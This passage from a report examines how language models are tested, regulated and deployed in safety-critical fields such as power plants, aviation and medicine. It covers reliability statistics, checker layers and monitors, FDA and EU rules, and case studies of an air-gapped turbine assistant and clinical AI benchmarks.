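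A developer's good record is not enough evidence either. If all ten systems built with a method have succeeded, and nothing else is known about the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one succeeds at 11 in 12. That falls far short of showing that a system will fail no more than once in a billion hours.

These results apply most strongly to systems that act many times a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system meets one demand a day, and testers can run each in a tenth of a second, the same target takes about 16 months to test. Computers have also become much cheaper since 1993. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and accepted that very long simulated tests had become feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulator and the oracle are right. The two also denied having set a fixed numerical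 limit, since what testers can show depends on the system and the evidence available.

They suggest that society could accept a less demanding target for some systems, at least at first, and openly treat this as a decision about acceptable risk. Their 1993 paper gives the example of robotic surgery, where even a moderately dependable machine could be safer than current practice.

### Why language models are harder to assess

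The 3/n rule holds only if the test cases match real use, the check for correct outputs is accurate, the results are independent of one another and the system stays the same. All four conditions are hard to meet for a language model.

Testers can check whether a shutdown system worked against its specification, but whether a summary of a patient's record is good enough is partly a matter of opinion, and experts disagree. Testers therefore often use another language model as the judge, but Zhao notes that such judges can favour an answer for its position, its length or its resemblance to their own output. Even a judge with a small error rate can raise far more false alarms than there are real failures. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 1 per cent of good answers. In 30,000 demands it raises about 300 false alarms, while a model that fails once in 10,000 times produces about three real failures.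 Experts then have to review every alarm to find the real failures, and they never see any that the judge missed.

*Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a demonstration in which one model played an anaesthetist and listed a patient's risks before surgery. Other models played specialists and listed the risks in their own fields, and a judge model scored how well the lists agreed. Part of the score depended on whether the evidence "factually supported" each statement, but the instructions did not define the phrase or state how much to deduct. The judge could also describe a formula for its score without doing the calculation. Clegg and colleagues recommend doing the arithmetic in ordinary program code, so that an assessor can trace it. The assessor would still not know whether the judge had correctly matched two names for the same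 risk. The demonstration shows how such a score can mislead, but the paper gives no error rates.

Testing is also difficult because a language model may respond differently to two requests that mean the same thing. A calculator treats "17+25" and "17 + 25" as the same sum because its programmers made it ignore spaces. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, shifted the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. This is an extreme figure for a small model from 2023, so it is a poor guide to current models. But testers who try only one wording of each request still learn little about how the model handles other wordings, and they need to know which wordings people use.

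Answers within a conversation also depend on one another, because the model reads what came before. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 long series of benchmark tasks without clearing the conversation. They fitted a statistical model in which a conversation moves between hidden states, each with its own success rates. Allowing several states improved predictions of later results for Claude on the reading tasks and for GPT-5.2 on the coding tasks, which suggests that successes and failures come in runs. The researchers chose the order of the tasks, so how strong the effect is in ordinary use is unknown.

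Runs of this kind make a test less informative than its size suggests. A model might answer correctly 2,000 times in 200 conversations of ten turns each. If the answers are independent, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.15 per cent on the failure rate. If each conversation goes either entirely right or entirely wrong, the test effectively covers only 200 demands, and the bound is 1.5 per cent.

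According to Zhao, a change to the model's weights, its instructions, the retrieval system, the filters or the software that routes requests may also invalidate the result, because all of these are parts of the tested configuration. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued that repairing a conventional program can introduce a new fault of any size, and that only another long run without failure restores confidence. A new model usually changes much more than a repair does. Anthropic replaced its leading public model of June 2026 in September, so an operator that followed the releases would have had three months' use from its six months of judging.

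An operator can avoid this by freezing the version, if the supplier allows it, but then misses later improvements. Zhao suggests light monitoring between full test campaigns and a new campaign after any important change. Even with a frozen model, the profile may drift because people change what they ask as they get used to a system.

### Statistical and formal assurance

With conventional software, engineers can also gain confidence by reasoning about how the program works. They can sometimes prove that a short program will never issue a dose above a limit, whatever its input. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) contrasts this formal assurance with generative AI, whose results are statistical predictions and support only claims about probability.

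Engineers usually build safe systems by dividing the system's requirements into precise requirements for each part, then checking each part, and each assembly of parts, against its own requirements. Shaw cites the safety engineer Philip Koopman's argument that machine learning breaks this approach because it is probabilistic rather than rigorous. If a supplier can promise only that a component is usually right, the engineer who assembles the system has no firm specification to build on.

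Formal methods also have limits, because a proof applies to a formal description of a program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Shaw retells a case from a chemical plant where the program was required to leave all controlled variables as they were if a fault occurred. The plant's engineers meant the temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought they meant the valve settings. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened the valve for the catalyst, which drives the reaction. The valve stayed open and the reactor overheated. A proof would not have revealed the mistake, because the program met the requirement as its programmers understood it. Rushby thinks that mistaken requirements are the main cause of failure in safety-critical systems. Statistical tests won't reveal such a mistake either if the oracle contains it.

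Shaw concludes that engineers should aim for "sufficient correctness" and decide how much confidence each application needs. The required confidence should rise with the damage a failure can do. It should also rise with the degree of automation, because a person is less likely to notice a problem in time when more of the work is automated.

### Surrounding the model with checks

The usual reply to these difficulties is that a model need not meet the whole system's target by itself. Zhao agrees that a component's target should follow from the system's requirements and account for safeguards and dependencies between the parts.

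Suppose a model proposes a wrong dose in 2 per cent of cases, and a checker catches 99 per cent of the wrong doses. Two wrong doses in 10,000 cases then get through (0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002). If a second checker is equally good and misses errors independently of the first, the figure falls, on paper, to two in a million.

Multiplying the layers' failure rates understates the overall failure rate if several layers tend to fail on the same cases. For example, one in ten of the model's errors might come from a case that is hard for everyone, such as a record with a misleading entry, and each checker might miss half of those errors but only 1 per cent of the rest.

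| Wrong doses that get through, per 10,000 cases | If checkers miss errors independently | If one error in ten is hard |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 200 | 200 |
| One checker | 2 | 12 |
| Two checkers | 0.02 | 5 |

With two checkers, the real figure is about 250 times what simple multiplication gives. Even this assumes that the two checkers' misses are unrelated among the hard cases. If both always miss the same hard cases, ten wrong doses get through.

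A hospital could easily overlook this problem if it tested a checker only on simple, planted errors, because the checker would catch 99 per cent of those but only about 94 per cent of the model's own errors. The hospital should therefore measure the checker on the model's own errors, but this takes as many cases as testing the model and checker together. To show that the checker misses less than 1 per cent of errors, it must catch about 300 in a row, and a model with a 2 per cent error rate needs 15,000 cases to produce that many. Testing the model and checker together against a target of two failures in 10,000 cases also takes 15,000 cases. Layers reduce the testing needed only when there is some other reason to believe that they fail independently.

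Software engineers learned this from N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs for the same task and the system takes a majority vote. In the best-known experiment, which Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on average 7 times in 10,000 inputs, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are inherently hard, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

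Testing cannot establish that versions of a program fail independently when their failure rates are very low. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together roughly once in 10 billion hours. If they instead failed together once in 10 million hours, testers could run the system for a hundred years and probably never see a joint failure.

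Language models may have the same weakness, since developers train them on much of the same text. Clegg and colleagues give the example of bleomycin, a cancer drug that can leave a patient's lungs vulnerable to high levels of oxygen for years. An anaesthetist who does not know about it may cause fatal damage with a routine procedure. If the anaesthetist model overlooks the drug and the specialist model lists it, the group's system lowers the score and calls for human review, but if both overlook it, the lists agree and the score stays high. In Shin's study of chest scans, a second model caught all 24 dangers that the first had left out, but by the 3/n rule this result is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 12 per cent.

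A better safeguard is a much simpler system that monitors the complex one and triggers a recovery when it detects a safety violation. Rushby describes aircraft that work this way. The monitor may be small enough for engineers to verify thoroughly and to estimate the probability that it is perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long it runs. A failure of the complex system on a given demand does not make the monitor more likely to have a flaw, so an assessor can multiply the two probabilities. If a model fails once in 1,000 demands and the assessor is 99 per cent confident that the monitor is perfect, the pair fails at most about once in 100,000. The 99 per cent is a judgement based on proofs and reviews, and testing alone could not justify it.

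A monitor catches only dangers that a simple rule can describe. It can block every dose above a fixed limit, but it will let through the wrong drug at an ordinary dose.

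## What do regulators and operators allow a model to do?

An operator that has tested a model and added checks on it may still lack permission to use it. Like the evidence engineers demand, the rules in critical sectors usually depend on what the software does, so a model may be allowed to draft a maintenance plan but not to close a valve.

### Industrial control

Operational technology is the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes, such as the pumps in a waterworks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025 with other American agencies and partners in six other countries. It advises that operators "almost certainly should not" use language models to make safety decisions. Its reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical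 decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information.

The guidance places uses of AI on the Purdue model, a common way of dividing an industrial network into levels.

| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Supplying data to train predictive models |
| 1 | Controllers for one process or production line | Small predictive models that detect anomalies or help maintain a safe state |
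| 2 | Control-room systems for one process or line | Predictive models that warn of early equipment faults |
| 3 | Systems that supervise a whole site | Predicting maintenance needs and advising operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve business processes |

The table describes typical practice, and CISA does not forbid language models below level 4. For AI that controls equipment directly, CISA recommends keeping a person in the loop and being ready to return to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should test a system away from live equipment first, then on realistic hardware, and only then in production. They should also know what share of its alarms are false.

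CISA illustrates the evidence it wants with a fictional system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The system succeeds if downtime falls by 25 per cent, maintenance costs fall by 15 per cent and overall equipment effectiveness rises by 10 per cent. These criteria measure operating results, so a system that predicted every failure but left downtime unchanged would not pass.

The guidance is voluntary, but an operator that decided a newer model no longer invents facts would have little to support that decision. CISA notes that international technical standards for AI are mostly written for office computing, and that AI may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

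### Aviation

Aviation authorities generally accept airborne software developed under a standard called DO-178C, which sets stricter requirements for software whose failure would do more damage. Developers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and trace the code back to a requirement.

Suppose a requirement states that a warning must sound when an aircraft is below 1,000 feet with its wheels up. An engineer can point to the lines of code that check the height and the wheels. For the most critical software, tests must also show that each condition can, on its own, change whether the warning sounds. The developer must remove or justify any code that serves no requirement.

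A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training. Nobody can identify which of them implement a required function, such as a warning, or show that the rest add no unwanted function. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, suggests that regulators may instead require software that monitors the model's outputs while it runs, but notes that certification would have to change to accept such evidence. Models can already help engineers write conventional flight software, because the finished code has to pass the same checks whoever wrote it.

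Aviation authorities have begun with more limited kinds of machine learning. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue, and favours introducing AI gradually. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but excludes those that keep learning in service. A frozen language model would not keep learning, but its developers would still have to show what it does in all the conditions in which it may operate.

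### Medicine

American law exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s January 2026 guidance, explains which software is exempt. According to a summary by the law firm Katten, *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, software is probably exempt if it uses ordinary clinical information, offers options rather than commands, and explains its reasoning clearly enough for a clinician to evaluate. Software that interprets images, issues time-critical directives or does not show its logic is likely to be regulated.

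Exempt functions include alerts about drug interactions and ranked lists of treatments, according to the CITI Program, a training provider. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that, under the 2026 guidance, the FDA now intends not to enforce device requirements on some software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate.

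The exemption is narrower for urgent problems. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* gives the example of software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and laboratory results. This software can be exempt, but becomes a regulated device if it predicts an imminent event. A hospital might therefore use a capable model for the long-term prediction but not the urgent one, where a correct warning could do more good. The rule is sound because a doctor with two minutes to act cannot check the model's reasoning. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has not clarified which decisions count as time-critical, so a careful developer will probably avoid borderline cases too.

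A developer offering a regulated function must satisfy the FDA that its product is safe and effective for a stated use. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI for a regulated function. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices To Shape Upcoming Guidance* describes two generative AI tools that draft chest X-ray reports for radiologists, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read. Both received the FDA's breakthrough designation in 2026, which is meant to speed development and review but does not permit sale.

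The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is still deciding what evidence to ask for. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, sets no policy. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a proposal modelled on how doctors qualify. Developers would first benchmark a device's clinical knowledge, safety behaviour and communication, then confirm its performance in realistic conditions. They might do this with past patient records, a period in which the device runs without affecting care, or a randomised trial. The discussion paper assesses risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do.

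### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI mainly by its use. It classes AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the supply of water, gas and electricity, as high-risk. Suppliers may sell such systems if they manage the risks, keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and show that the systems are suitably accurate, robust and secure.

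These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and the other uses in the same list. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The high-risk duties therefore cannot directly explain why a European utility makes little use of language models in late 2026, although a utility that buys equipment to last for decades may already be planning for them.

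The same regulation narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only assists users or improves efficiency does not perform a safety function. A model that decides when to shut a gas valve should therefore qualify, while one that summarises maintenance logs should not. Software that adjusts pumps to save electricity is meant to improve efficiency, but it may still qualify if its failure could burst a water main.

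Under the EU AI Act, aviation keeps its existing authorities and certification procedures, but the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

### Approving a model that keeps changing

Regulators and safety assessors normally approve a particular version of a product. Many products that use generative AI rely on another company's model, and National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* notes that the supplier may update that model after the product's release. Zhou's *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (2026) says such an update can change how a regulated product behaves without a visible change to the product's code. The maker may then need a new assessment as well as new tests.

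An update that improves a model's score can still introduce errors that existing precautions miss. Suppose a new version corrects 30 errors on a test of 1,000 cases and makes 10 new ones, so its accuracy rises by two percentage points. If a hospital has trained its staff and written its checks around the old version's weaknesses, they may not catch the 10 new errors.

Freezing the version avoids this, and the European rules give suppliers a reason to do it. A supplier that lawfully puts at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the new duties start can keep selling that type and model without meeting them, unless it significantly changes the design after that date. A supplier might therefore keep an older model in its product to avoid the cost of compliance, even when a newer one would be safer.

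The FDA's partial remedy is the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. This suits a company that intends to retrain its own image classifier on more scans. A plan is harder to write for a language model that another company has not built yet.

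One solution is to require every new version to meet the same test standard as the old one, instead of specifying the change itself. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* reports that the FDA is considering such repeat benchmarking, with a change control plan as one way to authorise it. The discussion paper includes a separate question about updates from outside suppliers. Repeat tests need many cases when errors are rare. By the 3/n rule, showing that serious errors occur in fewer than one case in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without such an error, so a manufacturer that adopts four updates a year would need about 12,000.

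A model's developer could give the FDA a file of information about the model for device makers to rely on. This would save some repeated work, but Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the file would not authorise the model for use in any device. Each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

### What operators refuse

Operators also turn down uses that the law permits. In October 2026 the technology chiefs of Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and other American health systems described AI uses that they still would not deploy (Bruce, *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy*, 2026). Health systems were nonetheless three times as likely as the wider American economy to pay for commercial AI licences, according to a survey cited in Becker's Hospital Review's *27% of health systems pay for commercial AI licenses*. The article also reports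 that some hospitals paused or limited generative tools after inaccurate output or unhelpful replies to patients.

South Shore Health, a single-hospital system in Massachusetts, has changed how it chooses AI tools so that it can turn down more of them. Its chief information officer, Sam Ash, who also treats patients in intensive care, set up a council of clinical, financial and operational leaders to decide which tools to adopt. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why some CIOs are reining in AI*, the hospital must decide how it will measure success before it evaluates a tool. For software that predicts when patients will deteriorate, the measure might be a change in transfers to intensive care.

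Besides safety, Ash considers staff time. A small hospital system has far fewer people than a large one to support many of the same technologies, and each new tool takes up some of their time. Such a system may reasonably turn down a safe and useful tool because another project would help patients more.

Individual clinicians set their own limits. Mint's *Hospitals are a proving ground for what AI can do* describes how Paul Friedman, a cardiologist at the Mayo Clinic, asked ChatGPT for published cases of a defibrillator implanted a few days after heart surgery. It supplied convincing references to reports that did not exist. Friedman still asks it medical questions, but now opens the references and reads at least the abstracts. Checking protects patients from invented studies but takes up some of the time the model saves.

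### Weighing delay against harm

Restrictions can deprive patients of a benefit. Mint reports that Samir Abboud, who heads emergency radiology at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, used to need at least 75 seconds to write an X-ray report and now takes about 45 with an AI draft to check. That saves about 50 minutes per 100 reports, in a department where hundreds of patients may be waiting and any of them could be dying. A hospital with no radiologist on duty at night might benefit much more, even from a less accurate system.

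Industry groups make a similar argument about regulation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a framework that is too strict or too lax could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber represents device makers and model developers, who would profit from faster approval. Its point is still valid where current care is poor, because patients there have more to lose from waiting.

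Past accidents are one reason for strict rules. Between 1985 and 1987, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and several died. The manufacturer had reused software from an earlier machine but left out that machine's separate hardware safeguards, which had hidden the software's faults. The software's good record in the earlier machine was therefore no evidence that it would be safe without them.

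Whether a review is worth the delay depends partly on how quickly people would notice that a product was harmful. Suppose a new hospital tool has an 80 per cent chance of preventing ten serious injuries a month and a 20 per cent chance of causing ten. During a year-long review that always identifies a harmful tool, an average of 96 injuries would occur that the tool would have prevented (0.8 × 10 × 12). If the hospital skips the review and would notice the harm after six months, the tool would cause an average of 12 injuries (0.2 × 10 × 6). But if a harmful tool would cause 100 injuries a month and go unnoticed for two years, the average would be 480 (0.2 × 100 × 24).

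According to Innolitics, the FDA's discussion paper raises the possibility of accepting more monitoring after release in place of some study beforehand. Monitoring after release would work best for errors that are found quickly, such as a mistake that a radiologist corrects in the software's draft report. If the radiologist misses the mistake, the patient may go to a different hospital months later, and nobody may connect the illness with the software.

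## What happens to a model's ability inside a restricted system?

Some sites allow language models but do not let engineering data leave the premises, so the model has to run on local machines cut off from the internet. The operator must choose a model small enough for its hardware and supply the model with documents that were not in its training data. The operator must also decide which steps to leave to the model and which to give to ordinary software. Depending on these choices, a capable model may be of little use, and a modest one can be useful.

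### Tracing a power-plant shutdown

GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines and their control systems, has installed a language-model assistant at two gas power plants. Engineers use it to investigate alarms and trips (emergency shutdowns). In *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, GE Vernova researchers Fu and Gabriel (2026) describe how they built the assistant and which designs they abandoned.

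A turbine controller runs a large network of small functions, called blocks, every few tens of milliseconds. A block might compare two numbers or combine several conditions, and signals carry its result to other blocks. When a protection signal becomes true, the controller shuts the turbine down. To find out why, an engineer starts at that signal and works backwards, finding the block that produced it, then the signals that feed that block, and so on. This can take hours and require a senior engineer's expertise.

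In October 2025 a unit tripped because a compressor bleed valve had not moved as commanded. The block behind the protection signal contained this condition:

(A or D) and (not B) and C

A is true when the valve's position differs from the command, D is a latch that holds the fault after it occurs, and B and C describe the state of the turbine. The logic shows which combinations can cause a trip, but the engineer needs measurements from the time of the event to tell which one did. In this case the command fell from 100 to 40 while the valve's reported position stayed near 97, so the valve had not moved.

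The model cannot answer such a question from general knowledge of turbines, because no two plants have identical control logic. It needs this plant's logic, and site policy requires that data to stay on the premises, so the model, the database and the rest of the assistant run on a single server at the plant.

### Reading the drawings with a model

The researchers started with a 6,979-page PDF of the control logic, the document that engineers routinely exchange. They gave each page to a model that reads images, asked it to list the blocks, signals and connections, and joined the results. Qwen 3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), took 3.1 hours on four high-end processors. Only about half of the connections it reported were real (a precision of 0.51). In a 100-page sample, it copied 75 per cent of the equations correctly, while Google's Gemini 3.1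 Pro copied 4 per cent correctly. Across the whole document, Qwen copied 36 per cent correctly.

If only about half the connections are real, they are nearly useless for tracing, because a trace follows several in a row. If each connection has an independent 51 per cent chance of being real, a trace of five is entirely right only 3.5 per cent of the time (0.51^5). The precision figure also does not account for real connections the model missed, which the researchers could not count.

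Much of the trouble came from the document. About 65 per cent of its pages were not diagrams, and the model found spurious items on them. Printed labels did not always match the controller's internal names, and connections between pages disappeared. A stronger model would probably have ignored the irrelevant pages and copied more equations, but it could not have recovered an internal name that the page did not show.

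Fu and Gabriel then asked the plant's controls engineers where the drawings came from and learned that the software that produced them could also export the control logic as a table, with one row for each input or output of each block. Ordinary code turned one controller's 168,220 rows into a searchable graph in under 10 seconds on a laptop. The team had not known about the export because engineers normally exchange the PDF, and had continued with the model because its output for single pages looked plausible. An image-reading model would still be useful at a plant that has only the drawings.

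### Letting an agent plan the search

Once the graph was reliable, the researchers built an agent that decided which searches to run and when to stop. The assistant needed only eight kinds of search, such as finding what feeds a signal or tracing the path between two blocks. The researchers therefore replaced the agent with software that identifies the kind of question and runs a fixed plan for it. They compared the two designs on 40 questions, asking each question three times and using the same graph and local 35-billion-parameter model.

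| Measure | Agent plans the search | Fixed plans |
|---|---|---|
| Average correctness score | 85% | 94% |
| Median response time | 14.2 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| Response time that 95% of answers met | 108.6 seconds | 12.7 seconds |
| Tokens (word fragments) processed per question | 24,000 | 1,200 |
| Overlap of retrieved items between repeated runs | 0.61 | 1.0 |

The fixed plans used a twentieth of the tokens the agent did and took a third of the time. They also retrieved the same items on every run, while the agent made anywhere from 0 to 31 searches. When the agent answered without searching, its answer could not have come from the plant's own logic. Long searches are a particular problem on a single server, where one slow answer can delay everyone else's.

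The difference in correctness is weaker evidence than the results for speed and repeatability, which don't depend on how the answers were marked. A language model marked the answers, and the questions came from templates that covered only the eight supported searches. The test therefore didn't measure an agent's main advantage, which is that it can handle requests nobody planned for. A much stronger model might also plan better, but the plant would have to be able to run it.

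### What the model still does

In the deployed version, the model interprets requests and explains results, and ordinary software does everything in between.

| Step | Performed by | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the kind of question | Simple phrase rules, or the model if the rules fail | Declines questions outside the eight kinds |
| Find the block or signal | Ordinary software | Asks the engineer if a name is ambiguous |
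| Search the graph | Ordinary software | Limits the search and records when a limit cuts it short |
| Explain the result | The model | Engineer also sees the retrieved graph, which the model cannot alter |
| Decide what happened and what to do | Engineer, with measurements from the event | Assistant cannot send commands to the plant |

The second safeguard is necessary because block names repeat. In one controller, the name RUNG_1 appears in more than 150 places, and an agent that chose the wrong block without saying so could give a convincing explanation of the wrong equipment.

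The model can still misidentify the kind of question or misdescribe what the software retrieved. For example, if it dropped the "not" from the bleed-valve condition, it would reverse part of the meaning. The engineer can catch this error only by checking the explanation against the graph.

Fu and Gabriel did not measure whether the assistant shortened diagnosis or outages. Their only field example replays the October 2025 trip after the event. Site policy prevents the installations from sending usage data to the company, so isolation limits the evidence about the model as well as the model itself. The plants could still record locally how long engineers take to agree on a cause, and the researchers list such measurements as future work.

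Cutting a search from several hours to five seconds may or may not shorten an outage, depending on what else delays the restart. If the plant has to wait two days for a new valve, a faster diagnosis may save no time. It could save half a day if the engineers would otherwise have ordered the wrong part.

### A reactor licensing exam on one workstation

GE Vernova's design requires little of the local model, but other uses need one that knows the subject and can run on a utility's own hardware. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) tested Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter open model from Google, on 14 past papers of the Generic Fundamentals Examination. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set this exam for would-be reactor operators until 2021. Each paper has 50 four-option multiple-choice questions, and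 the pass mark is 80 per cent, without rounding up.

The researchers improved the model in two ways. They fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on 3,577 questions from the commission's question banks, with explanations by a stronger model. They first removed questions whose wording matched the test papers. They also added retrieval, which gave the model up to four passages from the Department of Energy's handbooks with each question. The training and the exam both ran on one workstation, but the explanations came from an outside model.

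| Version of the model | Questions correct | Papers passed, of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.9% | 0 |
| Original with retrieval | 62.3% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned | 75.6% | 4 |
| Fine-tuned with retrieval | 79.8% | 8 |

Eight passes out of 14 may look like erratic performance, but it is what a model right at the pass mark should achieve. Suppose that a model has an 80 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others. Its chance of getting at least 40 out of 50 is:

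P(pass) = sum from k = 40 to 50 of C(50, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(50 − k) ≈ 0.58

C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose which k questions the model answers correctly. The same formula gives very different results for slightly weaker and stronger models:

| True accuracy | Chance of passing a 50-question paper |
|---|---|
| 75% | 26% |
| 80% | 58% |
| 85% | 88% |
| 90% | 99% |

Three of the 14 papers had only 49 usable questions but still required 40 correct answers. Allowing for that, a model with 80 per cent accuracy would pass 7.8 of the 14 papers on average. It would need roughly 87 per cent accuracy to pass about 19 papers in 20. A single pass on a short exam is therefore poor evidence that a person or a model has dependable knowledge.

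The improvements did not help with every kind of question. Retrieval raised the original model's score on text-only questions from 47 to 62 per cent but lowered its score on the 136 questions with figures from 71 to 63 per cent. The retrieval system passed on text from the handbooks but not their diagrams. With both fine-tuning and retrieval, the model scored 83 per cent on text-only questions but only 68 per cent on those with figures. The size of the loss is uncertain because there were so few figure questions. A utility that looked only at the total score would not notice the loss, even though many questions about plant components depend on diagrams.

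The exam covers general engineering knowledge such as reactor physics and thermodynamics. It has no questions on site-specific regulations, emergency operating procedures or technical specifications (the formal limits within which a plant must operate). Human candidates also had to pass a site-specific written exam and an operating test. Hwang and colleagues therefore recommend using the model only to assist a licensed operator, and note that even the best version gets about one question in five wrong.

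They did not test a leading hosted model on the same papers, so the study does not show how much ability the utility gives up by staying offline. Hosted models have a different weakness, which appeared in May 2025 when fourteen teams at Oak Ridge National Laboratory spent a day trying ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other models on problems in nuclear energy. *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models* (Almeldein, Alnaggar et al., 2025) reports that the most significant limitation was the models' inability to use in-house nuclear data. Teams working with restricted simulation programs could not get the models to write usable input files. Today's models are much stronger, but they still cannot use a file that the operator is not allowed to share with them.

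The choice between a hosted and a local model depends on whether each can do the task and whether it has the necessary information. Suppose a hosted model could do 95 per cent of a plant's tasks but is allowed to see the necessary data for only 30 per cent of those. It would succeed at about 29 per cent of all the tasks. A local model that could do 80 per cent, with data for 90 per cent of those, would succeed at 72 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how a weaker model can be more useful if it has access to more of the data.

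### Clinical products against general models

Many hospitals can use hosted models, so they can choose between a general model and a product built for medicine, such as OpenEvidence or UpToDate Expert AI, which both answer clinicians' questions. In June 2026 Eric Oermann of NYU Langone and colleagues published a comparison in *Nature Medicine* in which three general models beat both products. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the scores on 500 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam and 500 items from HealthBench, which compares answers with the views of expert clinicians.

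| System | Exam-style questions correct | HealthBench score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 |

On the exam questions, Claude Opus 4.6 beat OpenEvidence by only three questions in 500. The gap on HealthBench was much larger, but both tests are public. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that peer reviewers objected that the general models might have trained on the answers. The researchers therefore added 100 questions based on ones physicians had asked. Three physicians rated each answer without knowing which system wrote it, and the general models again scored higher.

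This last test is the most persuasive, but it has weaknesses. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, told Spichak that general models have an advantage in such ratings because they are more fluent and conversational. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and that the study had no rigorous clinical reference standard. OpenEvidence alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, because the researchers had earlier asked for access to its system for their own medical AI. Oermann stands by the results and the disclosures. A later comparison favoured OpenEvidence, but the company helped design and run the data collection and paid the physicians who judged the answers.

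Specialised products also did better on a test of potential harm. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Physicians, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions for how much good or harm each would do. The researchers then counted the cases in which following a system's advice could lead to severe harm because the advice was dangerous or left out something important.

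Across 20 general models and four clinical products with retrieval, the rate ranged from 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, and the clinical products had the lowest rates. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37 per cent of cases. More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions, such as a missing test or follow-up. These omissions may help to explain the conflicting results, because a physician who rates a fluent answer can easily overlook what is missing, whereas checking the answer against a list of necessary actions reveals it. Nobody has tested that explanation by applying both methods to the same answers, and the two studies used different models and cases.

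Wu and colleagues also found that an instruction to give complete recommendations improved the general models but made the clinical products worse. They suggest that the new instruction interfered with carefully tailored instructions already in the products. A hospital that adds its own prompts to a finished product may therefore make it perform worse.

### The same model with and without a guideline

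Comparing finished products cannot show which part of the scaffold helps, because vendors do not publish their underlying models or how they build on them. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of retrieval by having five models answer 50 questions about the German guideline for mouth cancer, first unaided and then with five passages from the guideline. A separate language model compared the answers with the correct ones, without being told which answers were written with the passages.

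| Model | Answers with hallucinations, unaided | With the guideline | Gain in accuracy on a 5-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64% | 4% | 0.86 |
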